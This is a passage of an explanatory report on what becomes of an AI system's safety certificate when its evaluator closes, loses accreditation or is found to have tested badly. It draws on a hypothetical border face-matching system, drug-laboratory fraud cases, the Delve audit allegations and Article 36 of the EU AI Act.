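# What should happen to an AI system's safety certification when its evaluator disappears

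## What a safety certificate rests on and how an evaluator can be lost

A safety certificate for an AI system is a dated statement that the system met specified safety requirements. The organization that tested or audited the system, called the evaluator, issues the certificate. Buyers and regulators rely on these certificates because they can rarely test the system themselves. The technical details are often confidential, and it takes an expert to understand them. But a certificate can run for years, and in that time its evaluator may go out of business, lose its official recognition, or turn out to have tested badly. Somebody then has to decide whether the certificate is still valid, whether the system can stay in use in the meantime, and who takes over the evaluator's job.

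*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), considers certification as one way to make AI companies prove their claims. It borrows a definition from the research institute Data & Society, under which an independent body certifies a system by stating that the system has met criteria fixed in advance. An independent evaluation therefore has to come first. The definition covers a system that has already met the criteria, but leaves open who will notice if the system stops meeting them.

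A hypothetical face-matching system for border posts compares a traveller's face at the gate with the photograph in the passport. It can wrongly accept an impostor who carries someone else's passport (a false match) or reject the passport's real owner (a false non-match). An evaluator measures both error rates, finds them within the required limits, and at month 0 issues a certificate for four years. The developer updates the model every three months. At month 10 the border agency loses the evaluator. By then the developer has updated the model three times, and the certificate has 38 months left, with twelve more updates due before it expires.

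### The chain behind the certificate

The border agency sees one document, but that document depends on a chain of organizations, starting with the developer. The developer builds the system and controls most of what an evaluator gets to see of it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sorted audits of the most capable general-purpose systems into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much the auditor must take on trust. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at level one and judged levels three and four not yet feasible. So even before anything happens to the evaluator, a careful assessment of a frontier model rests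 partly on the developer's word.

A certificate also rests on the evaluator and, in a mature system, on an accreditation body that formally recognizes the evaluator as competent and impartial. Accreditation lets a buyer who has never heard of the evaluator at least check whether someone has looked at its methods and finances. For frontier AI, accreditation is still mostly a plan. Brundage and colleagues recommended creating an accreditation program and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They modelled this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

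The regulator decides the certificate's legal effect. NTIA distinguished a voluntary scheme, which helps customers navigate the market, from mandatory certification before release, which amounts to a licence. If an evaluator's disappearance puts a certificate in doubt, a developer in a voluntary scheme has to explain the problem to its customers, while one under mandatory certification may have lost the right to sell.

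The buyer relies on the result and knows least about it. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, described how an evaluator can accept a narrow scope, test within it and issue a favorable report that customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wanted buyers to know who performed the assessment, what it covered and what it left out. In the border example, the agency may think of its gates as "certified" when the evaluator only measured error rates under indoor lighting. The agency could call and ask while the evaluator was in business, but at month 10, with the evaluator gone, it has only the written record.

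Developers commonly pay for their own audits. Brundage and colleagues urged work on other ways of paying, together with standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. Losing an evaluator gives a developer an opportunity to do this. It must quickly find a successor evaluator (the organization that takes over responsibility for the certificate), and it has a strong incentive to prefer one that will not reopen old questions.

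### Who evaluates AI systems in December 2026

Different kinds of organizations evaluate AI systems. In the European Union, notified bodies, evaluators officially designated to assess products against EU law, examine some high-risk AI systems. In the United States, several state laws and bills provide for independent verification organizations (IVOs), evaluators that a state licenses or designates to assess AI systems.

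Governments also test models themselves. In May 2026 the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their new models before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). A voluntary framework for frontier models followed in August, after a White House meeting with the leading companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the framework's contents private. This makes it hard for a buyer to know what a government evaluation covered or whether anyone will repeat it.

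Nonprofits and commercial firms do much of the rest, sometimes inside the same company. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges there that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should have access to or how they should report, and that there is no settled system for funding them.

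Desai pointed to something closer to an ordinary certificate, a joint offering from the AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and AIUC (a company that certifies AI agents). It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's controls, with AIUC-1, a certification for which testers retest the AI agents every quarter.

If METR closed, its published assessments would remain available and go out of date at the same rate as before, whereas customers of a certifier that retests every quarter would notice its closure within three months, when the next retest did not happen. Much third-party assessment of frontier AI does not produce a certificate. Brundage and colleagues found that developers who grant access to non-public information usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication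 of the work. Outsiders may not learn that an evaluator working under such a contract has stopped.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six of the largest companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which publicly commits the companies to outside assessment. The text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI, describes its four layers. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to have an internal team check those controls. It must then partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are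 working. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they uncover.

The accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, noted that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The companies later agreed, in early December, to hire their external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They also agreed to aim for a board committee meeting by the January deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

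Critics focused on the word "independent". Desai objected that the accord requires independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence demands or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. Schellman sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the point holds when checked against the four layers. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution objected more broadly in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to set the scope and scale of their own oversight.

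A partial definition was already available. Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organizations had put their names to AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They said a frontier AI company should not own or govern its evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make payment depend on the findings. They also asked companies to use several evaluators at once, for diversity of expertise and opinion. This would also help when an evaluator disappears, since a company that loses one of three evaluators still has two who know its systems.

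Reasonable people could disagree about whether Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would pass the test about other commercial business, and the accord gives no criteria for deciding. Without a rule for what qualifies an auditor, it is also harder to recognize when an evaluator has been lost, because no event can disqualify one. The four layers, as ANI reported them, contain no procedure for replacing an auditor who leaves. The auditor under the accord examines a company's controls, so a favorable report would not certify any particular model the way the border agency's certificate covers its gates.

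### The test and the upkeep

An evaluator supplies two things that are easy to confuse because they share a name. The first is evidence about the past, namely the error rates that a particular version of the face-matching system produced on a particular set of faces on a particular date. The second is continuing work: periodically checking that the system in use still performs (surveillance), approving changes, and handling complaints from, say, travellers whom the gates keep rejecting.

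People who study AI assurance have been calling for more continuing evaluation. NTIA held that responsibility for proving claims about a system should last for the system's whole life, and cited a comment from CDT, a civil-liberties group, that audits before deployment may miss how a system behaves in use. Brundage and colleagues went further, arguing that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They wanted auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and a finding to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. They would combine periodic deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as safety culture, with extra reviews after a major release or serious incident and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

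This is sensible, but the more a certificate depends on continuing work, the less of it survives the evaluator's closure. Suppose the border system's evaluator reviewed the updates at months 3, 6 and 9 and approved each without repeating the full test. When the evaluator closes at month 10, the measurements from month 0 are as reliable as they were the day before. But there is nobody to approve the update due at month 12 or to receive a traveller's complaint in month 11.

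An evaluator's closure does not prove that its test was bad. In some places the certificate may still lapse by law, on the argument that it was partly a promise to keep monitoring the system. But an agency that treats closure as proof of a bad test may shut down gates that work well and send every traveller to a manual desk, which has error rates of its own. It would also be a mistake to carry on as before and let up to twelve unexamined updates go live under a certificate that describes none of them.

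An evaluator that is running out of money may cut corners in its last months, and its records may be lost when it closes. These are reasons to examine the old evidence more closely, but they do not show that it was wrong.

### Three kinds of loss

Closure is one of three ways to lose an evaluator, and they do different damage.

| Kind of loss | What has happened | Evidence from before the loss | Continuing work |
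| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closure | The evaluator has shut down or stopped doing this kind of work | As good as it was, provided somebody kept the records | Stops |
| Loss of accreditation | An oversight body has withdrawn its recognition or declined to renew it | Uncertain until the reason is known | The evaluator may have the staff to do it but no longer has the standing |
| Finding of deficient work | A regulator, court or reviewer has concluded that the evaluator tested badly | In doubt wherever the fault reaches | May carry on, from a faulty starting point |

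When an evaluator closes or loses its accreditation, its certificates become *orphaned certificates*, whose issuer no longer exists or no longer has the standing to maintain them. If an evaluator's work is found deficient, some of its certificates may be *unduly issued certificates*, which it should not have granted on the evidence it had. Either problem can occur without the other. A sound certificate is orphaned if its evaluator goes bankrupt, and an evaluator that is solvent and accredited can still issue a certificate unduly.

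They also differ in whether they affect earlier approvals. Closure at month 10 matters from that month onward. A finding at month 10 that the evaluator used too few faces, or let the developer choose them, casts doubt on the first test at month 0 and on the three approvals the evaluator based on it. Loss of accreditation can have either effect, depending on the reason. If the evaluator let its recognition lapse because it was leaving the business, the case is much like a closure. If the oversight body withdrew recognition because the evaluator had hidden a financial tie to a developer, every certificate for that developer needs another look.

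In practice, one kind of loss can lead to another. A finding of deficient work can cost an evaluator its accreditation, after which its clients leave and the firm closes. An agency that hears only about the closure will treat the case as nothing more than that, and will trust a test it has good reason to doubt. At month 10, the border agency may have only a dead telephone line and a notice on a website, and any of the three kinds of loss could explain either one.

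## Finding out why the evaluator was lost and which results are affected

The border agency first has to find out why the evaluator disappeared, because the cause determines how much of the old evidence is in doubt. The agency can ask the accreditation body whether it had suspended the evaluator or opened an inquiry. It can ask the developer for whatever the evaluator wrote to clients in its last months, and it can search for court filings and inspection reports. It can also call former employees.

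Once the agency knows the cause, it has to identify the results that the fault could have affected. It can narrow them down by date, site, staff, type of test and client. Suppose a former employee reports that from month 2 onwards one technician left the hardest photographs out of the impostor checks. The test at month 0 still stands, as do the figures for wrongly rejected travellers if somebody else produced them. But the agency can no longer rely on the evaluator's finding that the updates at months 3, 6 and 9 did not make the system more likely to let impostors through.

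Each limit needs its own evidence. If nobody can establish who ran a test, the agency should treat it as doubtful, so that whoever lost the record doesn't benefit from losing it.

### What an accreditation register can show

ANAB, an American accreditation body, lists the certifiers whose accreditation it has withdrawn and gives a reason for each. These firms certify management systems, such as a company's arrangements for quality control or information security, and do not test AI models, but the list is still a useful record of why certifiers lose their recognition. It has 78 entries, dated from January 2020 to July 2026. ANAB gives the reason as "voluntary" for 72 of them, including ten in which another firm bought the certifier. In three more, the certification program itself had ended. One entry cites a scheme's requirements, and one concerns a Russian certifier, dropped when ANAB stopped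 all its work in Russia and Belarus over the war in Ukraine. Only one, for a firm called Graybie, reads "Financial/Nonconforming".

Most of the entries cover a single standard, so the certifier may have carried on with its other work. ANAB marks only 13 as "full scope", and eight of those are acquisitions. That is fairly good news for an agency like the one in the border example, since a buyer may have the old files and someone who can explain them.

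An entry marked "voluntary" may mean that a firm gave up its accreditation because the work no longer paid or because it expected to fail the next inspection. The stated reason can also change. ANAB suspended Graybie in October 2022 and gave the reason as "Financial". When it withdrew the accreditation six months later, it added "Nonconforming" but didn't explain what Graybie had done wrong. A client who checked only in October would have thought the problem was purely financial.

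A register entry is a reasonable place to start, but most entries contain almost no information about the quality of the evaluator's past work. The agency will often have a suspicion that it can neither confirm nor dismiss.

### What a pass is worth when the evaluator is in doubt

A calculation with assumed numbers shows how far such a suspicion should lower confidence in a certificate. In this example, 700 of 1,000 AI systems are safe, meaning they actually meet the requirements, so a system has a 70% chance of being safe before any test. A sound evaluator passes 95% of the safe systems and mistakenly passes 10% of the unsafe ones. A sham evaluator passes every system.

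| Who tested the systems | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Chance that a system with a pass is safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A sound evaluator | 665 of 700 | 30 of 300 | About 96% |
| A sham evaluator | 700 of 700 | 300 of 300 | 70% |
| An evaluator with a 40% chance of being a sham | 679 of 700 (expected) | 138 of 300 (expected) | About 83% |

The last column is the number of safe systems that pass, divided by all the systems that pass. For the sound evaluator that is 665 ÷ 695. In the bottom row, a safe system passes with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.97, and an unsafe one with probability 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that a system with a pass is safe is

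(0.70 × 0.97) ÷ (0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.46) ≈ 0.83.

A sham evaluator passes more systems than a sound one does, so a pass raises the chance that the evaluator was a sham from 40% to about 49%. Averaging 96% and 70% with weights of 60 and 40 ignores this, so the result, 85%, is slightly too high.

The drop from 96% to 83% means that the chance the system is unsafe has risen from about 4% to about 17%, roughly four times as high. Even a 10% chance that the evaluator was a sham nearly doubles the original 4%, to about 8%.

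In the worst case, the agency is back at 70%, where it would have been with no test. A worthless pass is usually no sign that the system is bad. But a developer with a weak system has a reason to seek out an evaluator that passes everything, so the clients of a known sham may have started out below 70%.

Other evidence can make up the difference. If a second, sound evaluator also passes the system, 83% becomes about 98%, and 70% becomes 96%. This assumes that the two evaluators don't tend to make the same mistakes. The 40% is the hardest number to estimate, and an agency with only a rumor to go on will be guessing. It can still try several values and see whether its decision changes.

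### How drug regulators dealt with discredited laboratories

Medicines regulators have had to make this kind of judgment for hundreds of products at once. Before a company can sell a generic drug, it generally has to show that the drug acts the same way in the body as the original. It often hires an outside laboratory to run the study, and one laboratory may work for dozens of companies. When a laboratory's work turns out to be unreliable, the regulator has to decide which of its studies to keep accepting.

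The best-documented American case is Cetero Research. *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*, a ProPublica investigation reprinted in Scientific American, traced the case to Cashton Briscoe, who operated a machine that measured drug levels in blood at Cetero's Houston laboratory. Cetero paid its Houston chemists by the number of test runs they finished in a day. Each run needed control samples, and when the controls came out wrong, the chemist was supposed to stop, recalibrate the machine and start again. Briscoe thought that several chemists were copying good control readings from one run into another. His lawyer wrote to the company about it in April 2009, and in June Briscoe called the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Inspectors arrived in May 2010, and employees brought them five years of data from some 1,400 drug trials.

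In July 2011 FDA announced that studies from April 2005 to June 2010 might have to be repeated or confirmed. Cetero Research (2011) answered the next day that it had found and reported the problem itself, and that a small number of chemists had recorded inaccurate dates and times. Cetero did contact the agency, but days after Briscoe had. Its lawyer later conceded that chemists had committed fraud but put the number at six, all of whom the company had fired. If FDA had accepted that account, it could have thrown out only the results those six had worked on.

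FDA went by date instead. FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* divided the studies into three periods:

- For April 2005 to February 2008, the drug company had to repeat the study, or reanalyze the stored samples if they were still stable enough.
- For March 2008 to August 2009, FDA would accept a study if an independent auditor checked all of Cetero's part in it against the raw electronic data. The company had to send FDA the full audit report whatever the outcome.
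- For September 2009 to June 2010, FDA would accept the study as it stood.

This is a sensible way to save effort, since only the oldest studies needed new scientific work, but it depended on the laboratory's records surviving. If Cetero had shredded its files, there would have been no raw data to audit, and the studies from the middle period would presumably have needed new work too.

The last cut-off is harder to defend. FDA chose September 1, 2009 because Cetero issued a written order that day to stop one kind of misconduct. According to public documents cited by Scientific American, inspectors kept finding deficiencies into December 2010. An order to stop misconduct is weak evidence that it stopped, so an agency that uses such a date should check a few results from just after it.

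FDA also had trouble finding out which drugs were involved. Most applications had come in on paper, and the agency could not tell from its own records which ones relied on Cetero, so it had to ask the manufacturers. They identified about 100 drugs, 81 of them generics. The companies had six months to submit new work. Six months after that deadline, in spring 2013, FDA had received submissions for 53 drugs and finished reviewing 21. It had pulled no drugs from the market, while the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had pulled seven Cetero-tested medicines.

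Janet Woodcock, who ran FDA's drug center, said that the risk was "quite low" and that the completed reviews had turned up no problems. She may well be right, but nobody outside the agency could check, because FDA would not release its risk assessment, the reviews or even the names of the drugs. Woodcock also said that some drugs did not need a new study because the company had supplied other test results that were good enough, but she did not say how many.

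Cetero filed for bankruptcy in 2012, changed its name to PRACS Institute, closed the Houston laboratory that October and went bankrupt again in March 2013. A client who first heard of the matter from the second bankruptcy notice would have thought it was an ordinary business failure.

EMA doubted a much wider range of results in the case of GVK Biosciences, a research company in Hyderabad, India. French inspectors had found that staff manipulated electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's activity, in some studies of generic medicines. EMA's *GVK Biosciences* explains that the agency no longer trusted trials at the site in general because the manipulation was systematic, appeared to have gone on for at least five years, and involved many people. GaBI Online's *EMA recommends suspending generics from GVK Bio* put the number of products under review at over 1,000, counting every form and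 strength of a medicine separately. About 300 of these stayed on sale because the companies had good enough data from elsewhere. In 2015, EMA recommended suspending the other 700 or so. If a national authority judged one of them critical for patients, it could stay available while the company took up to 12 months to submit new data.

The most recent of the three cases is Synapse Labs in Pune, India. In 2020, a Spanish inspector reported irregularities in studies that Synapse had conducted between 2009 and 2019, according to The Connexion's *72 medications used in France suspended due to ‘irregularities’*, and a second inspection in 2022 appeared to confirm them. EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2023) covers more than 400 medicines, of which about 35 had enough supporting data from other sources. EMA recommended suspending the rest. National authorities could delay suspending a critical medicine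 for up to two years, but its maker had to submit new data within one year. According to EMA's *Synapse*, a re-examination requested by some companies cleared one more medicine before the European Commission made the decision binding in May 2024.

| Laboratory and regulator | Period in doubt | Products affected | Cleared by other data | Deadline for new data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cetero (FDA, 2011) | April 2005 to June 2010, later narrowed to end in August 2009 | About 100 drugs | Some; FDA gave no number | Six months |
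| GVK Biosciences (EMA, 2015) | At least five years | Over 1,000 forms and strengths | About 300 | 12 months, for critical medicines |
| Synapse Labs (EMA, 2023–2024) | 2009 to 2019 | Over 400 medicines | About 36 | One year, for critical medicines |

About 30% of the GVK products but only about 9% of the Synapse products kept their approval, because their makers had a second source of evidence. A second evaluator serves the same purpose in the calculation above. A developer with safety results from only one evaluator is in the same position as most of Synapse's clients.

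EMA found no evidence that any of the GVK or Synapse medicines had harmed patients or failed to work, and FDA reported no sign of harm from the Cetero drugs. This offers some reassurance and is consistent with the idea that a product can be sound even if its test was flawed. But a generic that is slightly too weak may harm patients without anyone tracing the harm to the drug. Operators of the border gates would also have trouble detecting errors, because impostors who get through don't report them.

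The comparison with AI fails on speed. Four years passed between the first Spanish findings and the binding decision on Synapse. The pills did not change in that time, but the border system would have gone through sixteen updates.

### When the fault lies in a tool that auditors share

A similar dispute arose in 2026, much closer to the AI industry. Delve is a startup that helps companies, many of them AI startups, obtain SOC 2 reports on their security controls. In March an anonymous group of its customers published *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an investigation based on a leaked spreadsheet of client reports. The group alleged that the company invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself. It also alleged that outside audit firms then signed the results without real testing.

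The central evidence is how alike the reports are. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports had nearly identical wording, including the same grammatical mistakes. Of these reports, 259 were "Type II" reports, which cover how controls worked over a period of time. All 259 had the same auditor's conclusion, word for word, including a sentence with a word missing.

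Delve denies the allegations. It says that it does not issue reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It also says that what the group calls invented evidence is a set of standard templates. Two months later, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) still described the allegations as unproven.

Some of the sameness could be innocent, since auditors use standard wording and companies that start from one template will end up with similar descriptions of their controls. The identical conclusions are harder to explain, because an auditor is supposed to reach those separately for each client. Even so, they show only that the text had a common source. Someone could have done proper tests and then pasted in a stock paragraph. Dates would be more conclusive. DeepDelver claims that conclusions were written before the observation periods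 had ended and before clients had submitted evidence. A client can check this in its own files by comparing the date of the first draft with the end of the period it was supposed to cover.

If the allegations are true, a buyer trying to identify the affected results would need to ask every supplier which platform it had used. The alleged fault lay with Delve, the platform that prepared the material, so a search by the auditor's name would miss any audit firm that had signed Delve's drafts without attracting attention.

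A shared source also removes the reassurance of having many certificates. Suppose a company relies on thirty suppliers, each with a pass. On the assumed numbers above, it should expect about one of them to be unsafe if sound evaluators tested them independently, but nine if all thirty passes came from one sham evaluator.

After Delve's leadership denied everything, the clients in DeepDelver compared notes and investigated together. Customers further down the chain began to require independent verification before relying on a Delve-related report, according to Chio, whose company sells software for managing supplier risk and so gains from such caution. IANS, a security advisory firm, told Delve's clients to compare their reports with how their security actually worked, to get written confirmation that the auditor had designed and run its own tests, and to withdraw or narrow any public security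 claims until someone had checked them. This is good advice for anyone whose evaluator is under suspicion, and they can follow it before a court rules. Neither IANS nor Chio says how many clients paid for a new audit.

### An evaluator that stops only part of its work

An evaluator can also stay open but stop doing work that others relied on. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models. It does not issue certificates, but companies can use its published assessments when choosing a model. On November 8, 2026, the Associated Press reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The report, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also cited two former officials who said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.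 By then, the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

One director of the center lost the job in April after four days, and the next resigned in July after three months, according to Congressman Ro Khanna's letter to the Commerce Secretary (Khanna, 2026). In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports while the administration implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. That order set up a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The letter in Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers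 and researchers. Budd asked the White House to let the center publish again.

The news report's claim that the center had stopped publishing is too broad. NIST (2026), the center's parent institute, released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 17, weeks after the reported order. The same month, the center and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and draft guidance that is open for comment until February 2027. Khanna complained more narrowly that the center had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

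Sorting the center's work by subject is therefore more useful than asking whether it has closed. It still publishes on the capabilities and security of Chinese models, but according to Khanna, its findings on their political content have stopped. All the model assessments NIST lists from after the June order are of Chinese models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still includes evaluating American systems in the center's official mission, so tests of American models may be going on without anyone outside the government seeing the results. A buyer therefore can't infer from the lack of a report that a model passed or failed.

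The new reporting line also worries critics, who told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money, which would help, since it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Nobody in the report claimed that a finding had actually been changed. For now, a buyer can reasonably separate assessments made before the new arrangement from those made after it, and should ask who had to approve publication of any later one.

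Partial loss is easy to miss because no bankruptcy notice or register entry records it. How much it matters depends on what the buyer was using. A company that was waiting for the center's public tests of a new American model has in practice lost its evaluator, but one that runs GLM-5.3 has lost little so far.

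## Deciding whether the certificate still stands under European law

Once the border agency has some idea why its evaluator disappeared, it needs to know whether the certificate is still legally valid. The main EU rules are in Article 36 of the AI Act. When a notified body closes or loses its designation (its official appointment), its certificates can stay valid for nine months, but only if another notified body agrees in writing to take responsibility for the systems.

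### Which systems need a notified body, and from when

Many high-risk AI systems do not need a notified body. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps which ones do. A system that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows the procedure in the law governing that product, which may involve a notified body. In most of the other areas that the Act treats as high-risk, such as education and employment, developers check their own systems. Developers of biometric systems, however, need a notified body unless they have fully applied harmonized standards (official technical standards for meeting the law) or equivalent EU specifications, in which case they can choose to check their own systems.

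Ordinary passport gates probably fall outside even this rule. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, distinguish "biometric verification" from "remote biometric identification". Verification is a one-to-one check, such as comparing a face with a passport photograph, while remote identification means identifying people from a database without their active involvement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists the kinds of biometric system that notified bodies can apply to assess, which include remote identification but not verification. Jacobs and colleagues also mention exceptions for systems used by law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, which could well cover a border agency.

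Article 36 therefore applies to the hypothetical example only if we assume that the gates identify travellers from a database as they walk through and that none of the exceptions covers the agency. If the agency had bought a certificate that no law required, its validity would depend mainly on the contract.

The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for biometric systems and the other listed uses, and to August 2, 2028, for systems in regulated products. The postponement covers the classification of systems, the safety requirements and the duties of developers, but not the rules on notified bodies and certificates. One of those rules, Article 36, has applied since August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36*. The EU therefore already has rules for certificates whose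 issuer has disappeared. But the safety requirements those certificates are meant to cover do not apply yet, so doubts about the wording have had little chance to come up in practice.

Systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed. Gates installed in 2026 could therefore run for about four years without a certificate, though a developer who retrains the model every three months might lose the exemption much sooner.

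### Closure, suspension and withdrawal

*Article 36 Changes to Notifications*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the full article. Much depends on the "notifying authority", the national office that appoints and supervises notified bodies. It can suspend a body's designation, restrict it to part of the work, or withdraw it. European medical-device law follows much the same model.

| | Evaluator closes | Designation suspended or restricted | Designation withdrawn |
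| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What keeps the certificate valid | Another notified body confirms in writing that it will take responsibility | Either the notifying authority confirms that there is no risk and sets a timetable for fixing the problem, or it confirms that nobody will issue or amend the relevant certificates in the meantime and states whether the evaluator can still look after existing ones | The national authority in the developer's country confirms that there is no risk, and another notified body confirms in writing that it takes immediate responsibility |
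| Deadline for confirming | None stated | One month for the no-risk confirmation. If the evaluator cannot look after its certificates, the developer has three months to confirm a temporary replacement | None stated |
| How long the certificate lasts | Nine months after closure | No fixed limit | Nine months |
| Extension | None | None needed | Three months at a time, up to a disputed maximum |
| Successor's assessment due | Within the nine months | No full assessment required | Within 12 months of the withdrawal |

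An evaluator that decides to close must tell the notifying authority and its clients, the developers, as soon as possible, and at least a year ahead if the closure is planned. If the authority suspends, restricts or withdraws an evaluator's designation, the evaluator must tell the developers within ten days. Article 36 does not require anyone to tell the buyer, so the border agency may not hear unless the developer tells it. But the agency can check the public list of notified bodies, which Article 35 requires the European Commission (the EU's executive) to keep up to date.

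The conditions are lightest when an evaluator closes, because its clients need only persuade a successor to take over, and no authority has to confirm that the systems are safe. This makes sense if the firm has simply left the business, but the same conditions apply to a firm that closes just before an investigation, as Cetero could have done.

National authorities may also be reluctant to act against a local firm. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*, the Commission can then investigate the notified body directly, ask the member state to take corrective measures, and suspend, restrict or withdraw the body's designation if the member state fails to do so. The rules in Article 36 on existing certificates still apply, so the national authority that failed to act is also responsible for reviewing those certificates.

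After a withdrawal, the no-risk confirmation has to come from the member state where the developer has its registered place of business. A developer based outside the EU may not have a registered place of business in any member state, and Article 36 does not name another authority. The obvious solution is to use the country of the developer's legal representative in the EU. The Omnibus uses that rule to decide which country receives certain reports of serious incidents, but it made no such change to Article 36.

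### Certificates that should never have been issued

When an evaluator's designation is suspended, restricted or withdrawn, the notifying authority must assess how this affects the certificates the evaluator issued. It must report its findings to the Commission and the other member states within three months of notifying them of the change. It must also order the evaluator to suspend or withdraw any unduly issued certificates within a reasonable time. It then sends the details of those certificates to the authority in the developer's country, which takes any measures needed to avoid a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

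An unduly issued certificate gets none of the protection that other certificates have when the evaluator's designation is suspended or withdrawn. Article 36 does not define "unduly issued", but whether a certificate was unduly issued presumably depends on the evidence the evaluator had, not on how well the gates work.

The authority may need months to identify these certificates. Until then, a certificate that meets the other conditions remains formally valid, and the developer may be paying a successor to take it over. A strong suspicion about the evaluator gives the authority a reason to investigate but is not enough to end the certificate.

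Article 36 also makes the evaluator responsible for withdrawing the bad certificates, which an evaluator that no longer exists cannot do. The sensible reading is that such a certificate ends anyway, because the exception gives it no extra time. But the article does not expressly give the notifying authority the power to cancel it, and a developer with a lot of money at stake could dispute that it has ended.

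An evaluator cannot avoid a review of its certificates by closing. The paragraph on closure does not mention unduly issued certificates, but the authority must withdraw the designation of an evaluator that has closed, and that withdrawal obliges it to review the certificates.

### Nine months or twelve

After a withdrawal, the certificate lasts nine months, but the successor has 12 months to finish its assessment. If it takes all 12, the developer has no valid certificate for the last three unless the national authority grants an extension. After a closure, the certificate also lasts nine months, but the successor must finish within that time and no extension is available. If the successor finishes late, the developer has no valid certificate until the assessment is done.

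The wording on extensions is ambiguous. An authority may grant "additional periods of three months, which shall not exceed 12 months in total". If the total includes the original nine months, only one extension is possible, and the certificate ends on the day the successor's assessment is due. If it covers only the extensions, the certificate could last 21 months. The plural "periods" supports the longer reading. But the certificate is valid only if the successor finishes within 12 months, so there would be little reason to keep extending it after that. The shorter reading fits the rest of the provision better, and a developer would be unwise to plan on more than 12 months.

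It is also unclear which deadline applies after a closure. Because the notifying authority must withdraw a closed evaluator's designation, a developer could argue that the withdrawal rules apply, including the extension. The wording does not rule this out, but this reading would make the nine-month deadline for closures almost pointless, and lawyers generally read a specific rule as overriding a general one. Under that reading, the developer would also need the no-risk confirmation, which a simple closure does not require.

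There is also no deadline for the successor's letter. Article 36 requires that another notified body "has confirmed" its responsibility, which suggests that the letter should exist when the evaluator closes. If the letter arrives two months later, it is unclear whether the certificate was valid in between, or whether it can become valid again.

### If no successor volunteers

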